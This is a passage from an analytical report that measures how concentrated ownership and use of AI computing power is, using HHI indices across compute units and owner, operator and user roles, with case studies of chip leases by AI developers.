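Two published indices look comparable to the baseline, but neither is based on chip counts. Akimitsu reports an HHI of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.054 for computing and hardware, or 540 on the 10,000-point scale.

| Index | What the companies have shares of | HHI | Effective number |
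|---|---|---|---|
| Base table | H100e owned at the end of 2025 | 1,258 | 7.9 |
| Akimitsu, cloud | Cloud infrastructure revenue in 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Cen and colleagues, computing and hardware | Business ties reported from November 2022 to October 2026 | 540 | 18.4 |

Akimitsu's cloud index uses market data from the research firm Synergy Research Group. Akimitsu grades each figure in the paper as measured, derived, modelled or proxy, and grades the cloud figure as proxy. Akimitsu also acknowledges that the cloud market could be defined more narrowly, and that the broad definition lowers the index.

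Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63% of the revenue. Their squared shares add up to at least 1,323, the total if each has 21%, so the three must account for nearly all of the 1,410 points. In the base table they own 54.5% of the chips and contribute 1,070 points.

The most obvious reason for the difference is that Meta has no cloud business. Without the chips of Meta and xAI, which was not a cloud company either, the base table totals 17.15 million H100e. The three large cloud companies own 63.6% of these, almost exactly their share of cloud revenue, and the HHI is 1,521.

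This agreement is partly luck, because the companies rank in a different order by cloud revenue than by AI chips. Amazon is the largest by revenue but only third by chips. Cloud revenue includes ordinary computing, such as storage, databases and websites, which mostly does not run on AI chips, so a company with a large, long-established cloud business can have a much bigger share of the revenue than of the chips. Google's share of the chips is larger than its share of cloud revenue. Google says that only about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. The other half serves its own research and products and earns no cloud revenue, but it counts towards Google's 25% of the stock.

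Even an index based only on revenue from renting out AI chips would differ from one based on the chips' computing power. In its check on CoreWeave's fleet, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a newer Blackwell chip for $3. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so at those prices its owner would earn about $1.20 per H100e per hour, 40% less than the owner of an H100. Revenue shares would therefore understate the share of computing power held by companies with newer fleets.

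Estimates based on revenue would also understate the holdings of companies that grew late in the year, because revenue accumulates over twelve months while the stock is counted on a single date. CoreWeave added 260 of its 850 megawatts in the last quarter of 2025. Chips that started running in December earned little that year but count in full in the stock on 31 December.

Subletting causes another difference. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that Microsoft rents some computing power from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. Those customers pay Microsoft for chips that a neocloud owns, and adding both companies' revenue counts the same computing power twice.

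These effects do not all push the index in the same direction, so no simple correction would turn 1,410 into an index of chip ownership. The figure is useful for questions about the cloud market as a whole, but it is a weak check on the baseline, even though the two numbers are only 152 points apart.

### Counting business ties

Cen and colleagues measure how concentrated business relationships are. They searched Google month by month for news about 36 AI model developers and used a language model to extract the relationships described in the documents they found. Their index for computing and hardware covers 740 companies and the established ties among them, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships. A company's share is its portion of all these ties.

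The size of a deal has no effect on the index. Cen and colleagues merge repeated reports of the same kind of tie between two companies within a month into one. A $10 billion chip order counts as much as a small pilot project, and a relationship that stays in the news for six months can count six times. Companies that attract more press coverage tend to get larger shares. The searches also start from model developers, so the data are most complete for companies close to those developers.

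The index also mixes buyers of chips with sellers. Cen and colleagues group companies that deal mostly with each other into clusters, then count each company's links to other clusters. In computing, Nvidia comes first with 165 links, followed by AMD with 48. The top ten also includes Intel, Qualcomm, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and OpenAI, which owns few chips. Oracle and CoreWeave are not in the top ten.

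The method partly explains the low score. Every tie has two ends, so no company can have more than half of the total, and the index cannot exceed 0.5. The method also counts hundreds of companies with only a few ties each. If all 740 companies had equal shares, the index would be 0.00135, and the actual value, 0.054, is 40 times as high. The most connected tenth of the companies have 85.5% of the ties. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. Their score of 540 is therefore no reason to think that the baseline of 1,258 is too high.

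Nvidia is at the top of that network, and the supply of AI chips is also concentrated. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI chips, which alone implies an HHI of at least 7,396. Epoch AI's sales estimates, which include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, give Nvidia about 65% of the stock in H100e, which implies an HHI of at least 4,225. On either figure, the supply of AI chips is more than three times as concentrated as their ownership in the base table.

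## In what unit should computing power be counted?

The baseline HHI of 1,258 counts computing power in H100e. An analyst could instead count chips, the electricity they need, or their speed at some other kind of arithmetic. All of these fit one formula. Suppose holder i owns nᵢ₁ chips of the first type, nᵢ₂ of the second and so on, while the world has N₁, N₂ and so on. If each type has a weight w, the holder's percentage share is

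sᵢ = 100 × (w₁nᵢ₁ + w₂nᵢ₂ + …) / (w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + …)

With every weight equal to 1, the formula gives shares of the number of chips. With weights in watts, it gives shares of power.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, because the number cancels. One H100e is a fixed number of 8-bit operations per second, so shares in H100e are identical to shares of peak 8-bit FLOP/s, the most such operations per second that the chips' specifications allow. Other units can give different shares only because holders own different mixes of chips. Google has mostly TPUs, Amazon has many Trainium chips, Chinese companies have Huawei chips and weakened Nvidia models, and most other holders have ordinary Nvidia chips.

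To move from one unit to another, it is enough to know how each fleet differs from the world average. For power,

share of power = share of H100e × (holder's watts per H100e / world's watts per H100e)

A company whose chips need more electricity than average for the same computing power therefore looks larger in watts than in H100e.

### The H100e conversion

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. If a chip does not support 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate instead. The H100's 8-bit rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second and the TPU v7's is 4,614 trillion, so a TPU v7 counts as 2.33 H100e.

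"Dense" means the chip does all the multiplications. Some chips can skip part of the work when many of the numbers are zero, and their makers often advertise the resulting rate, which is twice as high. Lynskey's *Google TPUs Series* lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, which is the rate with skipping, alongside a 16-bit rate of 989 trillion, which is dense. Dividing the TPU's 4,614 by 3,958 would give 1.17 H100e, half the correct value.

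| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion per second) | 8-bit peak (trillion per second) | H100e | Rated power (W) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 700 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 1,200 | 475 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 1,400 | 554 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | 0.93 | 380 | 410 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 960 | 412 |
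| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 0.66 | 500 | 760 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 | 1,500–1,600 | 0.77 | 700 | 910 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 0.15 | 400 | 2,670 |

The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in Nvidia's large server racks, which are about 10% faster than the standalone chips. The H20 is a weakened model that Nvidia designed for China under US export controls. Huawei's figures are the least certain. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rate for the 910C and assumes it is about twice the 16-bit rate. For the older 910B, published 16-bit rates run from 280 to 400 trillion, depending on the variant. If the 910C were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, its weight would halve, the Chinese total would fall by about 0.25 million H100e, and the baseline HHI would rise to about 1,290.

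### Two fleets of a million chips

Suppose that one company owns a million H100s and another owns a million TPU v7s, and that nobody else has any chips.

| Unit | H100 fleet | TPU v7 fleet | Share of the TPU fleet | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 1.0 million | 2.33 million | 70% | 5,799 |
| Rated chip power | 700 MW | 960 MW | 58% | 5,123 |
| Number of chips | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 50% | 5,000 |

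The TPU fleet has 2.3 times the computing power but needs only 1.37 times the electricity. Its lead shrinks when fleets are measured by the electricity they need and disappears when they are measured by number of chips.

With two holders, the HHI is 5,000 + 2d², where d is the number of percentage points by which the larger share exceeds 50. The value of d is 7.83 in chip power, which adds 123 points to the index, and almost 20 in H100e, which adds 799. A change of unit therefore affects the HHI most when it changes the share of a holder that is already large.

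The result in power also depends on the TPU v7's wattage, on which sources disagree. Epoch AI uses 960 W, while Lynskey gives about 600 W. At 600 W, the TPU fleet would be the smaller of the two, with 46% of the power.

### 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit ratings

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store and process each number. Lower precision allows more operations per second but causes larger rounding errors. AI developers have moved to lower precision over time, and analysts have followed in the ratings they use. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), also counted in H100-equivalents but used 16-bit rates.

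Mostly, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings has little effect on the shares. Most chips, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits, so their weights relative to an H100 stay about the same. The exceptions are minor. Google's old TPU v4 has no faster 8-bit mode, so its weight falls from 0.28 of an H100 at 16 bits to 0.14 at 8 bits. The weight of the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, falls from 0.35 to 0.26. Going back to 16-bit ratings would raise the baseline HHI by only about 5 points.

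The choice of eight-bit number format is less visible but has a much larger effect. Epoch AI accepts either floating-point (FP8) or integer (INT8) operations. For the TPU v6e, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists an FP8 rate of 918 trillion operations per second, the same as its 16-bit rate. Epoch AI's weight of 0.93 corresponds to twice that rate, which the chip reaches only with integers. The v5p and v5e have the same limitation. These three models account for about 90% of the computing power of Google's TPUs. If only floating-point operations counted, their weights would halve, and Google's total holding would fall from 5.0 to about 3.3 million H100e.

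The better rate depends on the work. Integers are useful mainly for running a finished model, while training usually needs floating-point numbers. But a v6e also has 0.93 of an H100's speed in 16-bit training, since both chips then run at half their top 8-bit rate. The low weight of 0.46 is right only for work in FP8, where the H100 runs twice as fast as it does at 16 bits and the v6e gains no speed.

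Four-bit ratings would favour Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia's dense 4-bit rate is about 10,000 trillion operations per second for the B200 and 15,000 trillion for the B300, which are two and three times their respective 8-bit rates. The H100 and the TPU v7 have no comparable speed-up. If chips without a 4-bit mode were counted at their 8-bit rates, a B300 would count as 7.6 H100s and a TPU v7 would still count as 2.33. This weighting would make sense for companies that run models at 4 bits, but it would overstate how much computing power Nvidia's customers have for training at higher precision.

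### Chip, IT and facility power

A fleet's power in megawatts can refer to at least three quantities. Chip power is the sum of the chips' rated power, roughly the most they can draw for long periods. IT power adds the rest of the servers, the network and similar equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and losses in power distribution.

CoreWeave's figure of 1,472 W per H100 is IT power. The chip alone is rated at 700 W, and the server needs 1,275 W per chip. Epoch AI estimates that IT power is 2.1 times chip power for an H100, about 1.7 times for a B200 or a TPU v7, and 1.6 times for a B300.

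To estimate the power needs of whole facilities, Epoch AI multiplies rated chip power by 2.5, a figure based on a data centre with one type of Nvidia server. With this multiplier, it estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW). Elsewhere it says that facilities draw roughly twice the power of their chips. The difference matters for electricity planning but not for concentration, because applying the same multiplier to all holders leaves their shares unchanged.

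Errors arise when the boundary varies between holders. In the two-fleet case, the TPU fleet has 58% of the chip power and about 53% of the IT power. If an analyst used IT power for the H100s and chip power for the TPUs, the TPU fleet's share would be 960 / (1,472 + 960), or 39%. With the boundaries swapped, it would be 70%. Both errors are larger than the difference between the two correct shares.

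Real disclosures are easy to misread because companies often do not say which boundary they mean. Broadcom's chief executive said in March 2026 that the company was off to a good start on 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic. Epoch AI assumes that he meant IT power and calculates about 600,000 chips. The order would be for 1.04 million chips if he meant chip power, or about 420,000 if he meant facility power, assuming facility power is 2.5 times chip power.

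### When power is the better evidence

Power is the better starting point when a company discloses megawatts but not chips, as CoreWeave did through 2025 and as OpenAI does. An analyst who knew every holder's IT power could calculate shares of power directly. Converting power to H100e requires guessing which chips each holder owns, because one megawatt of IT power supports about 680 H100s (680 H100e), about 480 B200s (1,215 H100e), or enough TPU v7s to equal about 1,430 H100e.

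Epoch AI checked its estimate for CoreWeave against the Abilene campus, which it put at 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate of 781,000 for its running fleet. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main estimate implies 919 H100e per megawatt for CoreWeave, when its ratio should be well below Abilene's. Abilene has Blackwell chips, while CoreWeave's fleet includes many H100s, which provide less computing power per megawatt. Abilene's ratio is also lower than expected, since Epoch AI's own figures for power per chip imply about 1,100 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt for a site full of Blackwell chips. Either Abilene had spare power capacity or one of the conversion figures is off.

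Rated power also differs from electricity use, because a chip draws less than its rating when it is idle or waiting for data. Estimating a fleet's size from its electricity use would therefore give a lower figure than using the chips' specifications.

### The baseline in other units

Epoch AI's January 2026 table of sales by chip model can be used to estimate the rated power of the chips in the base table. It lists the number of chips, their H100e and their rated power for each quarter, but for Nvidia and Google it covers only the first weeks of the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic on chip sales, gives totals for that whole quarter of 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia and 976,000 for Google. If the mix of models stayed the same until the end of the quarter, the Nvidia chips sold outside China average about 590 W per H100e, and Google's TPUs about 580 W.

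These averages are surprisingly close. The newest TPUs need only about 410 W per H100e, but Google also bought more than two million v5e chips, which need over 1,100 W per H100e. Nvidia's average likewise mixes efficient Blackwells with older chips.

Google's TPUs (3.8 million H100e) and Nvidia chips (1.2 million H100e) then come to 2.91 GW. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips have a rated power of 0.70 GW, and the rest of its holding adds 0.93 GW at the Nvidia average. The rest includes Amazon's older chips, because the sales table has no power rating for them. The Chinese figure is the sum of the power for each chip model, and the figures for all other holders use the Nvidia average.

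| Holder | Share of H100e (%) | Chip power (GW) | Share of chip power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25.0 | 2.91 | 22.9 |
| Microsoft | 17.0 | 2.01 | 15.8 |
| Amazon | 12.5 | 1.63 | 12.8 |
| Meta | 11.5 | 1.36 | 10.7 |
| Oracle | 5.5 | 0.65 | 5.1 |
| CoreWeave | 4.25 | 0.50 | 3.9 |
| xAI | 2.75 | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| Chinese companies | 5.5 | 1.42 | 11.2 |
| Unlisted holders | 16.0 | 1.89 | 14.9 |
| Total | 100 | 12.69 | 100 |

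Multiplying the 12.7 GW total by Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 gives a facility power of about 32 GW, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 30 GW.

In chip power, the HHI is about 1,105 and CR4 is 62%. Compared with H100e, Chinese companies' share doubles, Amazon's rises slightly, and everyone else's falls. Nearly all of the change in the HHI comes from China. If Chinese companies' chips needed the same 590 W per H100e as Nvidia's other chips, the HHI would be about 1,250, almost the same as in H100e. Models that Nvidia weakened because of export controls, mostly 1.5 million H20s, account for half of Chinese companies' chip power. Each H20 draws up to 400 W but has only 15% of an H100's peak rate.

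The estimate is too coarse to separate the smaller companies. xAI and CoreWeave may have newer or older chips than average, and a company that bought mostly B200s would need about 475 W per H100e instead of 590. Epoch AI's *Records* describes a version of the ownership data with a power estimate for each owner and chip designer, which would be a better basis for a published index.

Mixing chip power with IT power would also distort the shares. If CoreWeave's 0.50 GW of chip power were replaced with its disclosed 0.85 GW of IT power, its share of the total would rise from 3.9% to 6.5%, and it would appear to own more than Oracle.

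The same method gives the indices in other units. For the count of chips, the main inputs are 6.3 million TPUs, 3.0 million Chinese-owned chips and an average of 1.53 H100e per Nvidia chip sold outside China.

| Unit | Google's share | HHI | CR4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e (8-bit, integer or floating-point) | 25% | 1,258 | 66% |
| 8-bit, floating-point only | 18% | 1,124 | 64% |
| 4-bit where available | 18% | 1,128 | 64% |
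| Rated chip power | 23% | 1,105 | 62% |
| Number of chips | 36% | 1,614 | 66% |

Google's TPUs explain most of the differences. They are numerous but mostly small, so Google has more than a third of the chips. With floating-point or 4-bit ratings, Google's share falls so far that Microsoft becomes the largest holder, with 19 or 20% of the total. The floating-point row also halves the weights of Huawei's chips, but it does not adjust those of Nvidia's old A100s and Amazon's early chips because there are too few of them to matter much.

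CR4 stays between 62% and 66% in every row, because the same four companies remain at the top and gains by one partly offset losses by another. The HHI varies by about 500 points but stays below 1,800 in every unit.

### Rated and delivered performance

All these ratings describe what a chip can do at best, but in practice a chip often sits idle until data arrives from its memory. When a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the chip must read much of the model from memory for each step, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, which is why Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training.

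According to Google's specifications, the v6e has twice the peak 16-bit performance of the v5p, but its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data, is 1,638 gigabytes per second, compared with 2,765 for the v5p. In a unit based on bandwidth, the older v5p would count for more than the v6e.

The choice of unit matters more for the H20. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses H100e throughout, says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models, despite its low peak rate, because it has so much memory bandwidth. If each H20 counted as a full H100, Chinese companies' holdings would rise from 1.1 to 2.4 million units and the baseline HHI would fall to about 1,110. A proper index of capacity for running models would need to reweight all the other chips too, so this figure shows only that the H20's weight matters to the index.

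Software also affects how much of a chip's peak performance a buyer can use. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips reach their specified performance, and notes that Huawei's had not appeared in ClusterMAX, a rating of computing clusters. Adjusting the figures for Huawei's chips downward would move the index in the opposite direction from the correction for the H20.

Chips with the same H100e can differ in cost per token. For one set of conditions, SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* gives the cost of generating a million tokens as $0.222 on a B200 and $0.276 on a B300, although both count as 2.53 H100e. The cost is $0.181 on a TPU v7, which counts as slightly fewer H100e. These figures depend on the price of the hardware as well as its speed, so they cannot serve as weights for computing power, but they are useful for comparing what the same budget can buy.

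One could multiply each holder's H100e by the fraction of the peak that it achieves. If everyone achieved the same fraction, the shares would not change. If, hypothetically, Google achieved 40% and everyone else 30%, Google's share of delivered operations would be 31% and the HHI about 1,490. A gap of that size would move the index more than switching from H100e to power does. Companies do not publish the figures needed for this correction across their fleets. The correction would also change what the index measures, because a company that leaves chips idle still controls them and can use them later.

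H100e is therefore the best default for an index of who could train large models, provided that the analyst states the precision and whether integer operations count. An index of who could serve the most users should also give weight to memory bandwidth and 4-bit speed. Rated power suits questions about electricity and sites, and has the advantage that power connections and buildings can outlast the chips. An owner that replaces H100s with newer models gains computing power without necessarily needing more megawatts. A plain count of chips measures computing power poorly, but it is the natural unit for an inspector checking that every exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be.

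## Does a chip count for its owner or its user?

An analyst has to assign each chip to a company, but the chip's legal owner, operator and user may be different companies. The owner can sell the chip or pledge it against a loan. The operator runs the machines and can switch a customer's access on or off. The user decides what the chip computes. When Google trains its own AI models on its own chips, it fills all three roles. At Project Rainier, a large campus in Indiana, Amazon owns and operates the chips, and Anthropic uses them.

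An index of legal owners shows who would lose money if chips lost their value. An index of operators shows how many companies could cut off a customer, or would have to cooperate if a government wanted a customer cut off. An index of users shows how many organisations could train a large model now.

The base table is closest to an index of operators. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, to show which companies control the chips, and counts rented chips as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have no rows of their own. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), describes a deliberate policy of "partnering rather than owning".

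### What five AI labs used in December 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five leading AI developers used for research, training and serving customers. The five include Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, and SpaceXAI, the new name of xAI. A chip counts as used if the developer has it available, even if it is sometimes idle. Each 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimate's distribution. The last two columns are this report's calculations, based on about 16 million H100e in operation, a figure that assumes installation takes one quarter.

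| User | Million H100e | 90% interval | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 10.9 | 118.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 9.9 | 97.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7.4 | 55.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6.2 | 38.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| Everyone else | 9.87 | no estimate | 61.7 | not squared |
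| Total | 16.0 | | 100 | 325 |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from electrical power. Friar puts the company's computing capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that these figures refer to IT power. In the other 10% of cases, the model treats them as facility power and divides them by 1.1 to 1.7 to get IT power. After allowances for rounding and errors in OpenAI's own figure, the median is 1,950 MW.

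The next step is to guess which chips the power supports. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched Nvidia's sales mix, after a delay. That gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. A Hopper chip needs about 1,453 W of IT power and a Blackwell chip about 2,090 W. Together, 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell need 4,240 W and provide 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt:

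1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW = 1.80 million H100e

This shortcut ignores OpenAI's older A100 chips and the possibility that 1.9 GW covers whole facilities. The full simulation gives 1.74 million H100e. A separate model, based on reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending model gives 506,000 and the power-based simulation gives 384,000.

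Anthropic's figure is also estimated from power, but it relies on a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. Epoch AI attributes about half of that to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per megawatt than the rest of the fleet. Spending suggests a smaller fleet, because Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo's 1.4 GW is about 74% of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

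SpaceXAI's range is narrow because the company has described its two Colossus sites in detail. Epoch AI's documentation gives an estimate of 635,000 H100e, compared with 615,000 in its announcement, but using the higher figure adds only one point to the HHI.

### Why the DeepMind and Meta ranges are wide

For Google and Meta, the total is fairly well known, but the division between uses is not. Google had about 3.42 million H100e in operation, about half of it for Google Cloud. Some of that half still serves DeepMind's models, because Google Cloud sells access to them to businesses. If c is the cloud's share of the total, a is DeepMind's share of the cloud part and b is its share of the rest, then

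DeepMind's share = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Epoch AI uses 50% for c and medians of 35% for a (range 20 to 61%) and 57% for b (range 40 to 81%), which gives 46%. The ranges rest largely on guesswork. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's computing power. That fits poorly with Google's own figure for the cloud, because if the cloud business takes 50% and training 40%, only 10% is left for Google's consumer chatbot, search, advertising and everything else.

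Meta had about 1.72 million H100e in operation. Much of this compute runs the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI estimates the AI division's share at 33 to 81%. The evidence includes off-hand remarks by analysts on a podcast and Meta's statement that most of its 2025 capex would go to its core business. Capex pays for more than AI chips, so the statement doesn't establish how the chips were divided. The model adds about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have rented by the end of the year.

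### Indices of use

With these figures, CR4 is about 34% and the HHI is at least 325. The corresponding figures for owners are 66% and 1,258.

Missing data explains part of that gap, but not all of it. The user table covers only 38% of the stock, compared with 78.5% in the base table, and both calculations leave out the rest. If nobody outside the user table uses more than Meta Superintelligence Labs, which uses 6.2% of the stock, the HHI is highest when the remaining 61.7% is split among users of that size. They would add 61.7 × 6.2, or about 384 points, for a total of about 710. Use would still be much less concentrated than ownership.

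That assumption could be wrong, because Epoch AI knows little about Microsoft's and Amazon's internal AI work, and either company might use more than a million H100e itself. The table also counts labs instead of companies. If Google's row included all its compute except what its cloud business rents to others or uses to run other developers' models, it would rise to about 2.3 million H100e. If Meta's row included its recommender systems, it would rise to 1.8 million. With both changes, the HHI would be at least 525 and CR4 would be 44%. The narrower rows suit an index of who develops leading AI models, while the wider rows suit an index of which companies use AI chips for any purpose.

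Dividing by the five labs' combined 6.13 million H100e instead of 16 million gives an HHI of about 2,219. Like the 2,042 for the seven named owners, this measures only how evenly chips are divided within the group. Five equal labs would score 2,000, so the labs' unequal sizes add only about 219 points, and any index restricted to five labs will exceed the 1,800 mark in the merger guidelines.

### Hard cases

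| Chips | Legal owner | Operator | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene campus, Texas | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Colossus 1, since May 2026 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX and outside investors | SpaceX | SpaceXAI; Anthropic rents part |
| TPU racks financed in 2026 | AI XPV Platform | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | Anthropic |

Oracle leases its data-centre buildings, so Abilene also has a landlord. The landlord can own the building without owning any chips, so it gets no share in any of the indices. The chips count for Oracle in the ownership index and for OpenAI in the use index. The 250,000 H100e running there by September 2025 equal more than a fifth of Oracle's holding at the end of 2025.

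Joint ownership of Colossus 2 hardly affects the HHI. The part running at the end of 2025 provided about 278,000 H100e. If outside investors owned all of that part through a single separate company, xAI's entry in the base table would halve and the HHI would fall by about 4 points.

If SpaceX had no significant AI chips of its own, its takeover of xAI changes only the owner's name in the table. A stricter analyst might also combine Tesla with SpaceX, because Elon Musk runs both companies. Combining xAI's 2.75% of the stock with Tesla's 0.6% would add 2 × 2.75 × 0.6, or about 3 points, to the index.

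Minority investments raise the same question on a larger scale. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and supply it. Treating DeepMind and Anthropic as one user would add 2 × 9.9 × 7.4, or about 147 points, to the index of use. But investing in a company is not the same as controlling it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, which is a good reason to keep Anthropic separate.

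A lease can change the index of use but leaves the ownership index unchanged. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. If the lease had already applied in December 2025, SpaceXAI's use would have been 0.34 million H100e and Anthropic's 1.47 million, and the HHI of use would have been 344 instead of 325. Adding the chips to Anthropic's row without removing them from SpaceXAI's would wrongly give about 354.

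### Anthropic's TPUs

Anthropic has so far relied far more on leasing TPUs than on buying them, although its $21 billion order looked like the start of a large fleet of its own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold the assets and debts of a particular deal). AI XPV Platform buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange the sale of the racks.

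Deliveries had begun by August 2026. Epoch AI gives no number of racks, but expects lenders to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus also shows that it has bought little outright. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Even if all $482 million had gone on TPUs at Epoch AI's estimated price of $12,000 each, it would have bought only about 40,000 chips, or 94,000 H100e.

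The leased racks move the ownership index far more than any other hard case. The deal covers more than 1 GW of TPU systems. If that figure refers to IT power and the racks contain TPU v7s, a gigawatt provides about 1.43 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Adding these chips to the base table, with everything else unchanged, gives an HHI of about 1,141 if they count as a new holder's and about 1,452 if they count as Google's because Google designed them.

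The HHI is the same whether the new row is assigned to Anthropic or to AI XPV Platform, because Anthropic owns almost no other chips. That could change, since Broadcom and the investors want the platform to finance more than 20 GW of chips by the end of 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. An index based on legal ownership might then count chips used by competing labs as the holdings of one very large owner.

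This deal covers only some of Anthropic's TPUs. Tom's Hardware describes 1 GW coming online in 2026 under an agreement with Google Cloud, and separate TPU capacity that Broadcom will supply from 2027. An ownership index should count the chips that Anthropic rents through Google Cloud as Google's. Before adding up announced gigawatts, an analyst needs to check whether two announcements describe the same racks.

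### Counting each chip once

A table with a row for each owner and a column for each user prevents most of these errors. Let xᵢⱼ be the computing power that company i owns and company j uses. Then

holding of owner i = xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + …

holding of user j = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + …

Both sets of holdings add up to the same total. Double counting happens when an analyst takes some holdings from the rows and others from the columns. If the analyst adds OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic's 1.19 million to the base table, the shares add up to 115%, because those chips are already in the rows of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. The HHI rises from 1,258 to about 1,370. If the analyst also raises the total so that the shares add up to 100%, the HHI falls to about 1,042, below the original 1,258.

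An index should use one role and one date, and assign each chip to exactly one holder in that role. An index of control should assign a special-purpose vehicle's chips to the company that can decide what happens to them during the lease, which for AI XPV Platform is Anthropic. A company that rents chips and sublets them is neither their owner nor their user. For example, Google has agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX from October 2026. If Google passes them on to a cloud customer, they belong in SpaceX's row as owner and the customer's column as user.

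The chain of users also has to end somewhere, or everyone who asks a chatbot a question would count. It can reasonably end at the company that could reassign the chips to other work, such as training. For models sold through cloud companies, Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts, which treat similar arrangements differently. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on other companies' clouds, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total, of which they make up roughly 10%. OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise that total by up to 25% and the HHI of use from 325 to about 392. Excluding Anthropic's would lower the HHI by about 10 points. Either including or excluding such chips is defensible, but the same rule should apply to both companies.

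### Who has more power over a rented chip?

Owners have the stronger position when a contract can end soon. Musk said in May 2026 that SpaceX had asked for a 180-day lease on Colossus, with 90 days' notice on either side. SpaceX and Anthropic later extended it. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus describes two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and the earliest either side can give notice is January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other. SpaceX could therefore have some of the chips back by early April 2027. Owners also gain when chips are scarce, because they can charge more or choose another tenant at renewal. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% so far that year.

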